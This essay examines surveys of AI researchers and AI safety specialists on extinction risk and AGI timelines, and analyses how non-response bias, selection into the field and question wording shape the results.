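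AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Someone who has barely considered a danger is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to warn people about it, so this is good evidence that the 5% figure did not come from people already very worried about AI. It is weaker evidence that 5% is what the profession thinks, because people who enjoy speculative questions might be more willing both to answer a survey about the future and to take strange outcomes seriously. People who have barely thought about a subject may also choose 5% because it seems a safe way to say "unlikely but possible".

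Some people refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they didn't want to participate. Twelve people used it, and two of them mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent. One disliked advocacy for slowing AI, and the other thought long-term risks drew attention away from systemic problems. AI Impacts suggests such motives might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though it thinks this unlikely. In 2023 that would have been about 1,570 people. If all of them put the risk below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, 53% of the invited authors would still put it at 5% or more.

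The survey's funding might also discourage some researchers from taking part. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, which has supported effective altruism, a movement increasingly concerned with existential risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with this focus. AI Impacts answers that it has little reason to please funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias while trying to create it. This is a reasonable defence of its motives, but researchers who distrust the movement may still refuse to take part, and they would probably be less worried about extinction than average.

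### What the check on non-respondents found

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. She suggested that surveys like this attract people who get less email and people keen to make their voices heard, which would skew responses toward junior researchers.

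Grace and colleagues could partly test for non-response bias. They took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public information to estimate each person's gender, region, citation count, the year they started a doctorate, and whether they worked in industry or academia. They then checked whether the groups that were less likely to respond also held different views.

| Group | Participation in 2023 | How the group's answers differed |
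|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median risk of 5%, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% of the base rate | 59% gave at least a 5% risk, compared with 58% overall |
| People in Asia | 84% of the base rate | Median risk of 10% among those with first degrees from Asia, compared with 5% for North America and Europe |

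The shortage of women probably makes the results slightly overstate concern about AI, but there are too few women in the field for this to matter much. If women make up 10% of non-respondents, they make up about 6.6% of respondents, so correcting the balance would raise their share of the sample by only about three percentage points. Even if no woman had put the risk at 5% or more, the overall share of respondents doing so would fall only from 58% to 56%. The shortage of people from Asia has the opposite effect. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave higher estimates of risk and expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents, so correcting this shortage would probably raise the measured level of concern a little.

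Mitchell was right that senior people answered less often, but their answers were much like everyone else's. The clearest exception was researchers with at least 20 years in their current field, 48% of whom gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Including more of them would slightly lower the overall percentage.

These comparisons can't rule out a bias that depends directly on opinion. Researchers' websites may list their employer and doctorate, but seldom their estimate of the probability of extinction. Two people who look identical in these data could hold opposite views about AI, and those views might lead one to answer the survey and the other to ignore it. Müller and Bostrom had a small test of this, in three late replies from people who had first ignored them. For a better test, AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing how the results change.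 If the extra respondents were less worried than those who answered for the usual payment, the people who still didn't respond would probably be less worried too.

### How large the bias would have to be

Critics on online forums have attacked the 15% response rate, pointing out that some leading medical journals want surveys to reach about 60%. AI Impacts compares its rate with an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median of 26% and suggested that about 10% was normal for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. A larger survey from University College London, which asked researchers about AI in an open question, had a response rate of 4%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't answer, the share of all invited authors who put the risk at 5% or more could be anywhere from 9% to 94%.

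Suppose that only 25% of the invited authors put the risk at 5% or more. To make up half of the respondents, they would have to be three times as likely to answer as everyone else. For example, if 30% of them and 10% of the others answered, each group would supply 7.5 respondents for every 100 authors invited, and the overall response rate would be 15%, as in the real survey.

By the same reasoning, for any result, the odds of worry among everyone invited equal the odds among respondents divided by the ratio of the two response rates. In the actual survey, 58% of respondents (odds of about 1.37 to 1) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance.

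| Response rate of worried people relative to others | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as high | 67% | 48% |
| Equal | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times as high | 48% | 29% |
| Twice as high | 41% | 23% |
| Three times as high | 31% | 17% |

In each column, "worried" means anyone at or above the threshold in that column.

It is hard to believe that worried researchers responded at three times the rate of calm ones. The invitation didn't mention risk, so worried researchers would have had to recognise the survey or work out its subject. Suppose that those who didn't recognise it answered at the same 10% rate as calm researchers. For the worried group's overall rate to reach 30%, 22% of the group would have had to recognise the survey, and all of them would have had to answer it. That would be about 1,000 people, or 37% of all respondents. But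 only 10.3% of respondents reported having given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a great deal of thought, and anyone who answered the survey to express fears about extinction would presumably be in that group.

A much smaller bias would be enough to move the headline median below 5%, however. If worried people were 1.4 times as likely to answer as others, with response rates of about 17.5% and 12.5%, fewer than half of the invited authors would put the risk at 5% or more. Participation differed by about this much or more between men and women, and between academia and industry, so a similar gap between worried and calm researchers would not be surprising.

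The survey therefore can't establish that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. It gives much stronger support to the claim that a large minority do, because even if worried researchers were three times as likely as others to respond, almost a third of all researchers would still see that much risk. AI Impacts says it ran the survey partly to test the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and the results contradict that assumption under any plausible non-response bias.

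### The filter before the invitation

All of these tests concern which 2,778 of the 18,459 invited authors responded. Even if every invited author had answered, the survey would have described only people who chose AI research, stayed in it and published at one of six venues. Mitchell told Scientific American that the six venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. Researchers whose employers keep their work secret also receive no invitation unless they publish something else.

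Surveying more venues can help show whether the choice of conferences affects the results. In 2023 Grace and colleagues compared authors from NeurIPS and ICML with authors from the four new venues and found similar opinions. The two groups' expected dates for high-level machine intelligence differed by about three months. But all six venues publish mainly technical work by people who decided that AI was worth a career. The comparison therefore shows that the choice among these venues made little difference, but not what people with the same mathematical training would have said if they had gone into physics or finance.

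Selection on entry and non-response bias could push the risk figures in opposite directions, as in the invented example of two fields. If the most worried people stay out of AI research, but worried authors are more likely than others to answer the survey, the two errors partly cancel. A survey that every author answered could then be further from the views of everyone with similar training than one that worried authors were more likely to answer.

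The surveys contain some evidence that researchers' backgrounds affect their forecasts. In all three published surveys, people with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than people with first degrees from North America. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on these forecasts in 2023. If experience in AI were the main influence, one would expect it to predict forecasts better than where people took their first degree. However, the comparisons by citations and experience involved only about 200 people each, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Where someone took their first degree may also affect what they are taught about AI and where they later work, in addition to reflecting the beliefs they started with.

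Changes between surveys give some evidence that researchers were learning. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. A constant selection effect can make all the dates too early or too late, but it can't produce a sudden change. Fourteen months is also a short time for a profession to replace enough of its members, and the old and new venues were similar, so the wider invitation list doesn't explain the change. Many researchers probably changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT and the other advances of that year, although the public excitement may also have influenced them.

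Views on the danger changed less. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. People who joined the field during those seven years could account for part of that rise. Comparing the answers of people who responded in both 2016 and 2023 would show how much of it came from researchers changing their minds.

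In 2023, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. They may be right, since they know the technology better than most people. But if the field had mainly attracted people who weren't worried about AI, its members would probably give the same answer, whether or not their lack of worry came from knowledge.

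### The surveys of 2024 and November 2026

AI Impacts has collected newer answers but does not seem to have published them by early December 2026. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked for more recent surveys, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. That October, AI Impacts again described them as coming soon. The most useful results for judging selection will be the share of people who finished, the number who opened the survey and left, and the answers of people who had barely thought about the subject. Recognition may be a bigger problem than before, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys received so much publicity. The only sign of it so far is that four respondents in 2024 mentioned Grace by name in their written answers, two of whom said they were familiar with her.

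A different survey made news on 7 November 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

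Non-response bias can easily create a narrow majority. Suppose 55% of respondents favoured slowing or stopping. If people with that view were about 1.2 times as likely to answer as others, the true share would be one half. How likely this is depends largely on the invitation. An email about the future of AI progress gives worried people little extra reason to respond, while one about catastrophic risk or a pause could easily produce a ratio of 1.2. It also matters who is invited, since a list with many safety researchers would have a majority for slowing even if everyone on it answered.

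If the survey passed those tests, it would suggest a considerable change since 2023. That year, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% chose slower progress, including 5% who wanted it much slower, while 27% chose the current speed and 39% wanted it faster. But the wording may explain part of the difference. The 2023 question concerned all AI progress and offered no option to stop, whereas the 2026 result concerns frontier development, which most conference authors don't do. A researcher who would resist a slowdown in the whole field might accept one that affected only a few large companies. The unpublished 2024 results could help show how much opinion has changed, because AI Impacts keeps nearly all of its questions the same between surveys.

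A poll of the public gives a rough idea of how people who never chose AI research feel about its pace. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, published that October. The 64% is far above the 35% of researchers who wanted slower progress in 2023, and selection on entry would produce a gap of that kind. The gap looks much narrower when the public is compared with the majority of researchers reported in November 2026. If researchers really have moved that far in three years, any leaning they had when they entered the field didn't stop them from changing their minds. But the three questions differ, and the public's views may also have changed since 2023.

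## The University College London survey of AI researchers' worries

AI Impacts found that the median researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. A team at University College London (UCL) asked a larger group an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people will use it. Most of the difference between the two results comes from the questions, not from who answered them.

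The UCL team found its researchers through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. It collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment. This group is broader than the one AI Impacts drew from six venues. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, though 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

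The paper dates from March 2026, but the survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, so it can't reflect later events. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* notes that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. 40% of respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. The 40% figure doesn't form a trend with the poll reported in November 2026, in which more than half of researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development, because disagreeing with "as quickly as possible" is a much milder position.

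### Three response rates from one survey

| What counts as a response | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completing it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Completing it and agreeing on the consent form | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%, using a standard formula that also counts partly finished questionnaires. AI Impacts, whose own survey they criticise, gives it as 4%, counting only the answers they analysed. Both figures are correct, though the higher one favours O'Donovan and colleagues and the lower one favours AI Impacts.

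About 18% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 opened its survey and 14% reached the end, compared with 7.6% and 5.3% for UCL, so both rates were more than twice UCL's. AI Impacts' own comparison of 15% with 4% suggests a ratio of almost four, but it doesn't count the two surveys in the same way.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe their 7.6% response rate as in line with the 8% in a similar survey of AI scientists, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022). The comparison favors UCL because Bao counted only people who had finished at least 80% of the questionnaire and left out 6,178 invitations that bounced. UCL's 5.3% completion rate is the closer match. If the same share of its emails bounced, about 17%, UCL's completion rate among people who could have received one would be 6.5%.

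AI Impacts also objects that UCL excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues kept only those from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, a rule with no obvious connection to opinions about AI. The 2,277 people who started the UCL survey but didn't finish it are more of a concern. They were 30% of those who started, while about 19% of the people who opened the AI Impacts survey didn't finish. If many people left the UCL survey because they disliked the questions, their views could differ from those of the people who stayed. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection occurred but report no test of its size or direction.

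A low response rate doesn't prove that a survey is biased. McClain and colleagues report a cumulative response rate of 3% for the Pew Research Center's poll of the American public, after allowing for everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later left it. But Pew can weight the answers to match official figures on the population. It can't do that for AI researchers, so the results of a survey of them depend much more on who replies.

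### What the 3% measures

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. The team tried sorting the answers with software, but found the results unhelpful and sorted them by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of this work and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

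The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk. But the survey had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The team's example of a "safety" answer was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety". The AI Impacts question treats human disempowerment as equivalent to extinction if it is severe and permanent.

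These five categories add up to 12% if no answer belonged to two of them. That is too high as a measure of existential worry, because the example given for "alignment and control" is about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests, which could describe a hospital or a court today. The true figure is probably between 3.4% and 12%, depending on which answers count as existential worry. Combining the categories for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use also raises their total, to nearly 25% of answers, so harmful use would still be about twice as common a worry as dangerous advanced AI.

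Many people gave more than the one thing requested. The category shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into almost 1.4 categories. Some of the 3.4% who mentioned extinction may therefore have mentioned something else too.

Karanam's subtitle says the survey suggests that researchers are not concerned about an existential threat. This doesn't follow, because people can be concerned about something that isn't their greatest worry. A researcher might be almost certain that AI will spread misinformation and also see a 5% chance that it will cause human extinction. She would write "5%" in the AI Impacts survey and "fake news" in the UCL one, and both answers would be sincere. In a group of 100 researchers, 58 could put the risk at 5% or more even if only three named it as their main worry. Conversely, someone who puts the risk at 1% might still name extinction, because nothing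 else would be as bad.

Karanam accepts that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. AI Impacts, for its part, concedes that researchers commonly seem to express more concern about other issues than about human extinction.

### How much the question explains, and how much the sample

Respondents to the UCL survey also ticked possible harms on a list borrowed from a survey of the British public. According to Tech Brew, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. In the open question, 8.8% mentioned misinformation, and about 5% mentioned privacy or training data. The same people answered both questions, so the difference comes from how the questions were framed rather than from selection.

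Respondents ticked misinformation on the list almost nine times as often as they named it in the open answers. If the same were true of existential risk, about 30% would have ticked it on a list. The ratio could easily be different for a danger that fewer people take seriously, so the 30% isn't an estimate. But it shows that a large minority could be concerned about existential risk even though only 3% named it in an open question.

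The sample explains much less. If people whose main worry is existential risk were only half as likely as others to answer the UCL survey, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%. If they were a third as likely, it would be 9.5%. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. For existential risk to be the main worry of that many researchers, those who have this worry would have to be about one-seventeenth as likely as others to answer the UCL survey, which is hard to believe.

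The mix of employers doesn't seem to matter either, since Karanam reports that the 3% was much the same in universities and industry. Belief in AGI matters more, since 5% of respondents who agreed that AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. About 51% of respondents agreed and 24% disagreed. Even a sample made up entirely of people who agreed would have reached only about 5%.

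Believers in AGI were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and they tended to see more benefits than risks. A field or conference that attracts people who expect AGI, like the AGI conferences Müller and Bostrom surveyed, could therefore end up with both more enthusiasts and more people worried about extinction.

The clearest way to separate the two explanations would be to split one sample at random, ask one half for a probability and the other for their greatest worry, and then ask each half the other question. This would show how many people who give a probability of 5% or 10% worry more about something else, and whether the order of the questions changes their answers.

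### The case for and against asking for probabilities

The UCL team chose an open question partly because it objects to asking researchers for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the AI Impacts survey treats its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, forecasts show little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ, and do not let them describe the risks in their own way. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

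AI Impacts replies that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. It argues that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. It agrees that researchers' forecasts are unreliable and inconsistent, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

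The complaint about diversity seems weak. In the AI Impacts survey, 42% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5% and 38% put it at 10% or more, so the disagreement is visible in the full range of answers, even if the median hides it. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because a researcher who has thought carefully and settled on 5% gives the same answer as one who has no idea and guesses 5%. AI Impacts also found a 69-year gap between the answers to two nearly identical questions about timing, which is another reason to distrust precise forecasts.

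Open answers are also incomplete. Someone who writes "misinformation" may be terrified or mildly annoyed, and may put the risk of extinction at zero or at 20%. The UCL team still asked for a prediction when it asked whether AGI is inevitable. It also contrasts the AI Impacts approach with a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whom it describes as reflecting on their own field. But 76% in that survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, which is also a forecast, in words instead of numbers.

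Another criticism is that people who aren't used to probabilities may write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

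AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers meant tiny numbers too. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than the others', although they had more time to notice such a mistake. These are good reasons to think that most people who wrote 5% meant more than one in a million, but weaker reasons to think they meant 5% rather than 1%, because few people have much practice telling such small chances apart.

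### Researchers and the British public

The UCL team reused questions from British polls to compare researchers with people who never chose the field. Only 9% of researchers thought that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

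Selection on entry would not have to be very strong to produce the first gap. If nobody ever changed their mind, people who think the risks outweigh the benefits would have to be about a quarter as likely as everyone else to become AI researchers. The second gap would need a ratio of more than 55 to one, which is still plausible because few people would spend a career on something they thought was no use to anyone. But people also learn what AI can do by working with it, and this could account for a large part of both gaps.

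The comparison is rough because the public poll took place months earlier and covered only one country, whereas the researchers lived all over the world. Researchers in Britain did, however, give similar answers to the rest. The general public also differs from AI researchers in education, income and age, any of which might affect opinions about technology. A better study would compare AI researchers with mathematicians or engineers who could have gone into AI but didn't.

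Researchers shared some of the public's worries, and both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, adds that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. These answers would be unlikely if only people who weren't worried about AI became researchers, but they could result if the field selected people who saw great benefits in AI, whatever they thought of the risks.

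O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those further away. The public doesn't fit this well, because it is further from AI than researchers are but much less enchanted by it. On a question about training data, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. The idea may still be right about company leaders and commentators, but the survey didn't compare researchers with them.

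### A gap in expected benefits

Bao's survey of American scientists shows the same pattern in more detail. Bao invited scientists who were corresponding authors on AI papers published between 2010 and 2020, and 2,352 completed most of the questionnaire in March and April 2022. They rated how likely each of ten effects of AI was, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). A sample of the American public had rated the same effects two years earlier.

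| Possible effect of AI | Scientists, 2022 | US public, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve people's health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Help fight terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Reduce bias in human decisions | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Displace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
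| Worsen inequalities | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Scientists rated the five benefits 4.8 on average, while the public rated them 3.9. Both groups rated the five risks 4.6 on average. If selection on entry to the field caused the difference, it acted mainly on people's hopes for AI. The ten effects didn't include human extinction, so these figures don't show whether people who fear it avoid the field.

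Bao also grouped people by their combination of views. The largest group of scientists, 41%, were ambivalent, expecting both large benefits and large risks. Another 21% were sceptics, who expected large risks and smaller benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues quote a later article by Bao, Calice and Brossard on the same survey, which also puts the ambivalent share at 41% but the sceptical share at 9.5%. The number of sceptics depends heavily on the statistical method. In both analyses, scientists were more often ambivalent and less often sceptical than the public.

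Bao's analysis suggests that scientists' views depended more on beliefs from outside work than on the type of work they did. Political ideology and attitudes to scientific authority explained 4.6% of the variation in how scientists rated the risks and 8.6% for the benefits. Their branch of research and their collaborations with other fields explained only another 0.7% and 0.2%. This would be expected if scientists brought many of their opinions with them. But Bao added the professional factors to the calculation last, so any influence they shared with the earlier factors didn't count towards them. All the factors together explained only 10% to 12% of the variation.

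To check for non-response bias, Bao compared people who answered the first invitation with those who answered only after reminders. The two groups had similar ages, genders and job titles, and Bao concluded that there was no obvious self-selection. The check is useful but limited, because it compared people's backgrounds and news habits, not their views on AI, and 92% of the scientists never answered.

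### How Pew found its experts

Pew's 2024 expert survey drew on a wider range of people than the others. McClain and colleagues listed the authors and speakers at 21 conferences, including technical meetings such as NeurIPS, the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and trade events such as the AI Summit New York. They found 8,377 people who appeared to live in the United States, and 1,013 of them (12%) completed the survey.

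Pew's first invitations brought very few replies. It then rewrote them to be more appealing and "emphasize topic salience", and offered $25 after a test. AI Impacts had instead kept its invitation vague. Pew's approach probably attracted more people who think AI is important, who could be enthusiasts, worriers or both.

The word "experts" may also suggest a more senior group than the one surveyed. About 40% of respondents were students, 40% were under 30, and 68% had worked on or studied AI for less than ten years. The results are more useful for studying selection because the younger experts had entered the field recently. Among experts under 30, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 54% of those aged 45 or over. Among the public, the figure was 21% for people under 30 and no more than 16% in any older group.

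Older experts aren't more optimistic than younger ones, as we would expect if experts became optimistic gradually through their work. Most of the difference from the public therefore seems to exist by the time people are students or junior researchers. Selection on entry would explain this, but so would a few years of university courses. The survey also compares different people at different ages rather than following the same people over time. Older experts may have started out less hopeful, or the most disappointed may have left.

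Pew's results also include exceptions to the pattern in Bao's survey, where the two groups rated risks alike. In McClain and colleagues, 56% of the public and 25% of experts were highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs, and 57% of the public and 37% of experts were highly concerned about people losing connection with each other. Experts were less hopeful about some jobs, with 62% expecting fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The two groups may have been thinking about different occupations when they answered the general question about jobs. Experts' own prospects may also have mattered, because 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, which may well have been an accurate forecast given the demand for their skills.

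The gap between men and women is wider in percentage points among experts than in the public. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a gap of 27 points. In the public, 22% of men and 12% of women did, a gap of 10 points. In both groups, men were nearly twice as likely as women to be positive.

If the field admitted only people above a certain level of enthusiasm, the men and women in it should be more alike than those outside. Something else must explain the gap between them. Women may have different experiences once they join. Half of the male experts thought the people who design AI take women's views into account at least somewhat well, but only 27% of the female experts agreed. Men and women may also enter by different routes. If more of the women came from the ethics conferences and more of the men from the technical ones, differences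 in their type of work would explain part of the gap. Pew's breakdowns by gender, age and employer can't show whether they did.

The gender gap explains little of the difference between experts and the public, because experts were about three times as likely to be positive as members of the public of the same gender.

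## Surveys of people who work on AI safety

People take up AI research for many reasons, but few would work on AI safety if they thought the danger was negligible. Respondents to surveys of safety specialists are therefore much more strongly selected for concern about AI risk than respondents to surveys of conference authors. In the newest survey of specialists, from February 2026, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%.

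The respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA described the 2023 summit as invitation-only and meant for professionals who work on existential risk directly or indirectly (for example, by making grants). In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the organisers call the 2026 attendees "leaders and key thinkers". They warn that the sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve dedicated attention.

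The question behind the 25% figure covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not only AI. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. Another attributed most of the risk to the later effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war.

The respondents' estimates of the risk ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50%. Without the nine people who gave 70% or more, the mean would drop from 34% to somewhere between 23% and 28%.

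Respondents agreed much more about dates. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033, the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave a date after 2045. By one commenter's reading of AI Impacts' 2023 results, the middle half of conference authors' answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Another commenter attributed the difference partly to selection on entry, and added that people who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

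Some of the difference must also come from more than two years of rapid progress, and from a definition that covers 90% of jobs instead of all of them. Prediction markets, which don't depend on safety specialists, also give dates in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. Selection has probably removed the late dates from the summit's answers without changing the middle answer much.

Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with only 59 respondents, the correlation could be due to chance.

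### What an invitation list adds

When an event is invitation-only, its organisers choose among people who have already entered the field. One commenter on the summit survey thought CEA had favoured people who share the outlook of effective altruism and of two offices where many of its supporters work. He guessed that this group represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers accepted that the event leaned this way.

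A second commenter listed five groups that care about existential risk but are somewhat separate from this circle: MIRI, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study risks from many interacting AI systems and from society's response, and people around the AI company Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

It is hard to tell which way this pushed the result. Some of the missing people, such as those at MIRI, are probably more worried than the average attendee, while academic researchers may be less worried. Assuming the 30% guess is right, a mean estimate of 10% among the other 70% of the field would make the whole field's mean about 17% instead of 34%, and a mean of 60% would make it about 52%.

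The published figures also leave out anyone who answered but didn't agree to share their answers. The organisers acknowledge this as a further bias, but didn't publish how many people they invited or how many withheld consent. By contrast, *Key EA decision-makers on the future of EA*, which covers a similar survey from 2023, reports that 41 of the 45 people asked before another invitation-only event replied. It also names most of the invitees, so readers can judge what sort of people answered.

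A reading list may also have influenced the summit's results on spending priorities. Seventy-three percent of respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. The first commenter pointed out that the organisers had given attendees a list in which prominent members of the community recommended this. The organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much of it. Any influence from the list would be social pressure or learning, not selection, and would probably affect priorities more than estimates of overall risk.

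Respondents slightly favored spending less on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, and only 15% put technical safety research among the areas that most needed more resources. These results fit poorly with the theory that safety specialists exaggerate the danger to attract money for alignment. They fit better if the specialists want the money for policy and advocacy, which ranked near the top and which many of them may work on.

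### The surveys of 2020 and 2021

Two earlier surveys covered much the same field. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among possible explanations. The five listed were a single hostile superintelligence, many AI systems that seek influence, AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people want, war, and deliberate misuse.

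The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed sharply despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, yet 64% of respondents gave no more than 10% to at least three of them. Respondents also reported low confidence, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Whatever brought these people into the field had not selected for belief in one particular scenario.

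Carlier, Clarke and Schuett first published only part of their results, leaving out the overall probability of catastrophe. The blogger Scott Alexander described the rest in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median estimate was about 10%, rising to about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. For the next 50 years, the median was about 5%. Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

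*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports the other survey, which put two questions to roughly 117 people in May 2021. Both asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, one because of too little technical safety research and the other because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Question | Median | Range |
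|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2020 | 135 | 75 (56%) | Existential catastrophe from AI | About 10% | 0.1% to 100% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | About 117 | 44 (38%) | Drastic loss from too little safety research | 20% | At least 2% to 98% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | About 117 | 44 (38%) | Drastic loss from AI not doing what deployers intended | 30% | At least 2% to 96% |
| Summit, 2026 | Not published | 59 published | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% | 5% to 95% |

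Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote directly to its research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked representatives of five other organisations to pass the survey on to colleagues who worked on long-term risk. At OpenAI, the survey was shared in an 85-person chat channel with a request that only people who did such work reply, so some respondents decided for themselves whether they belonged to the field. MIRI's staff made up 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, which suggests that they didn't dominate the sample, although 17 of the 44 respondents named no employer.

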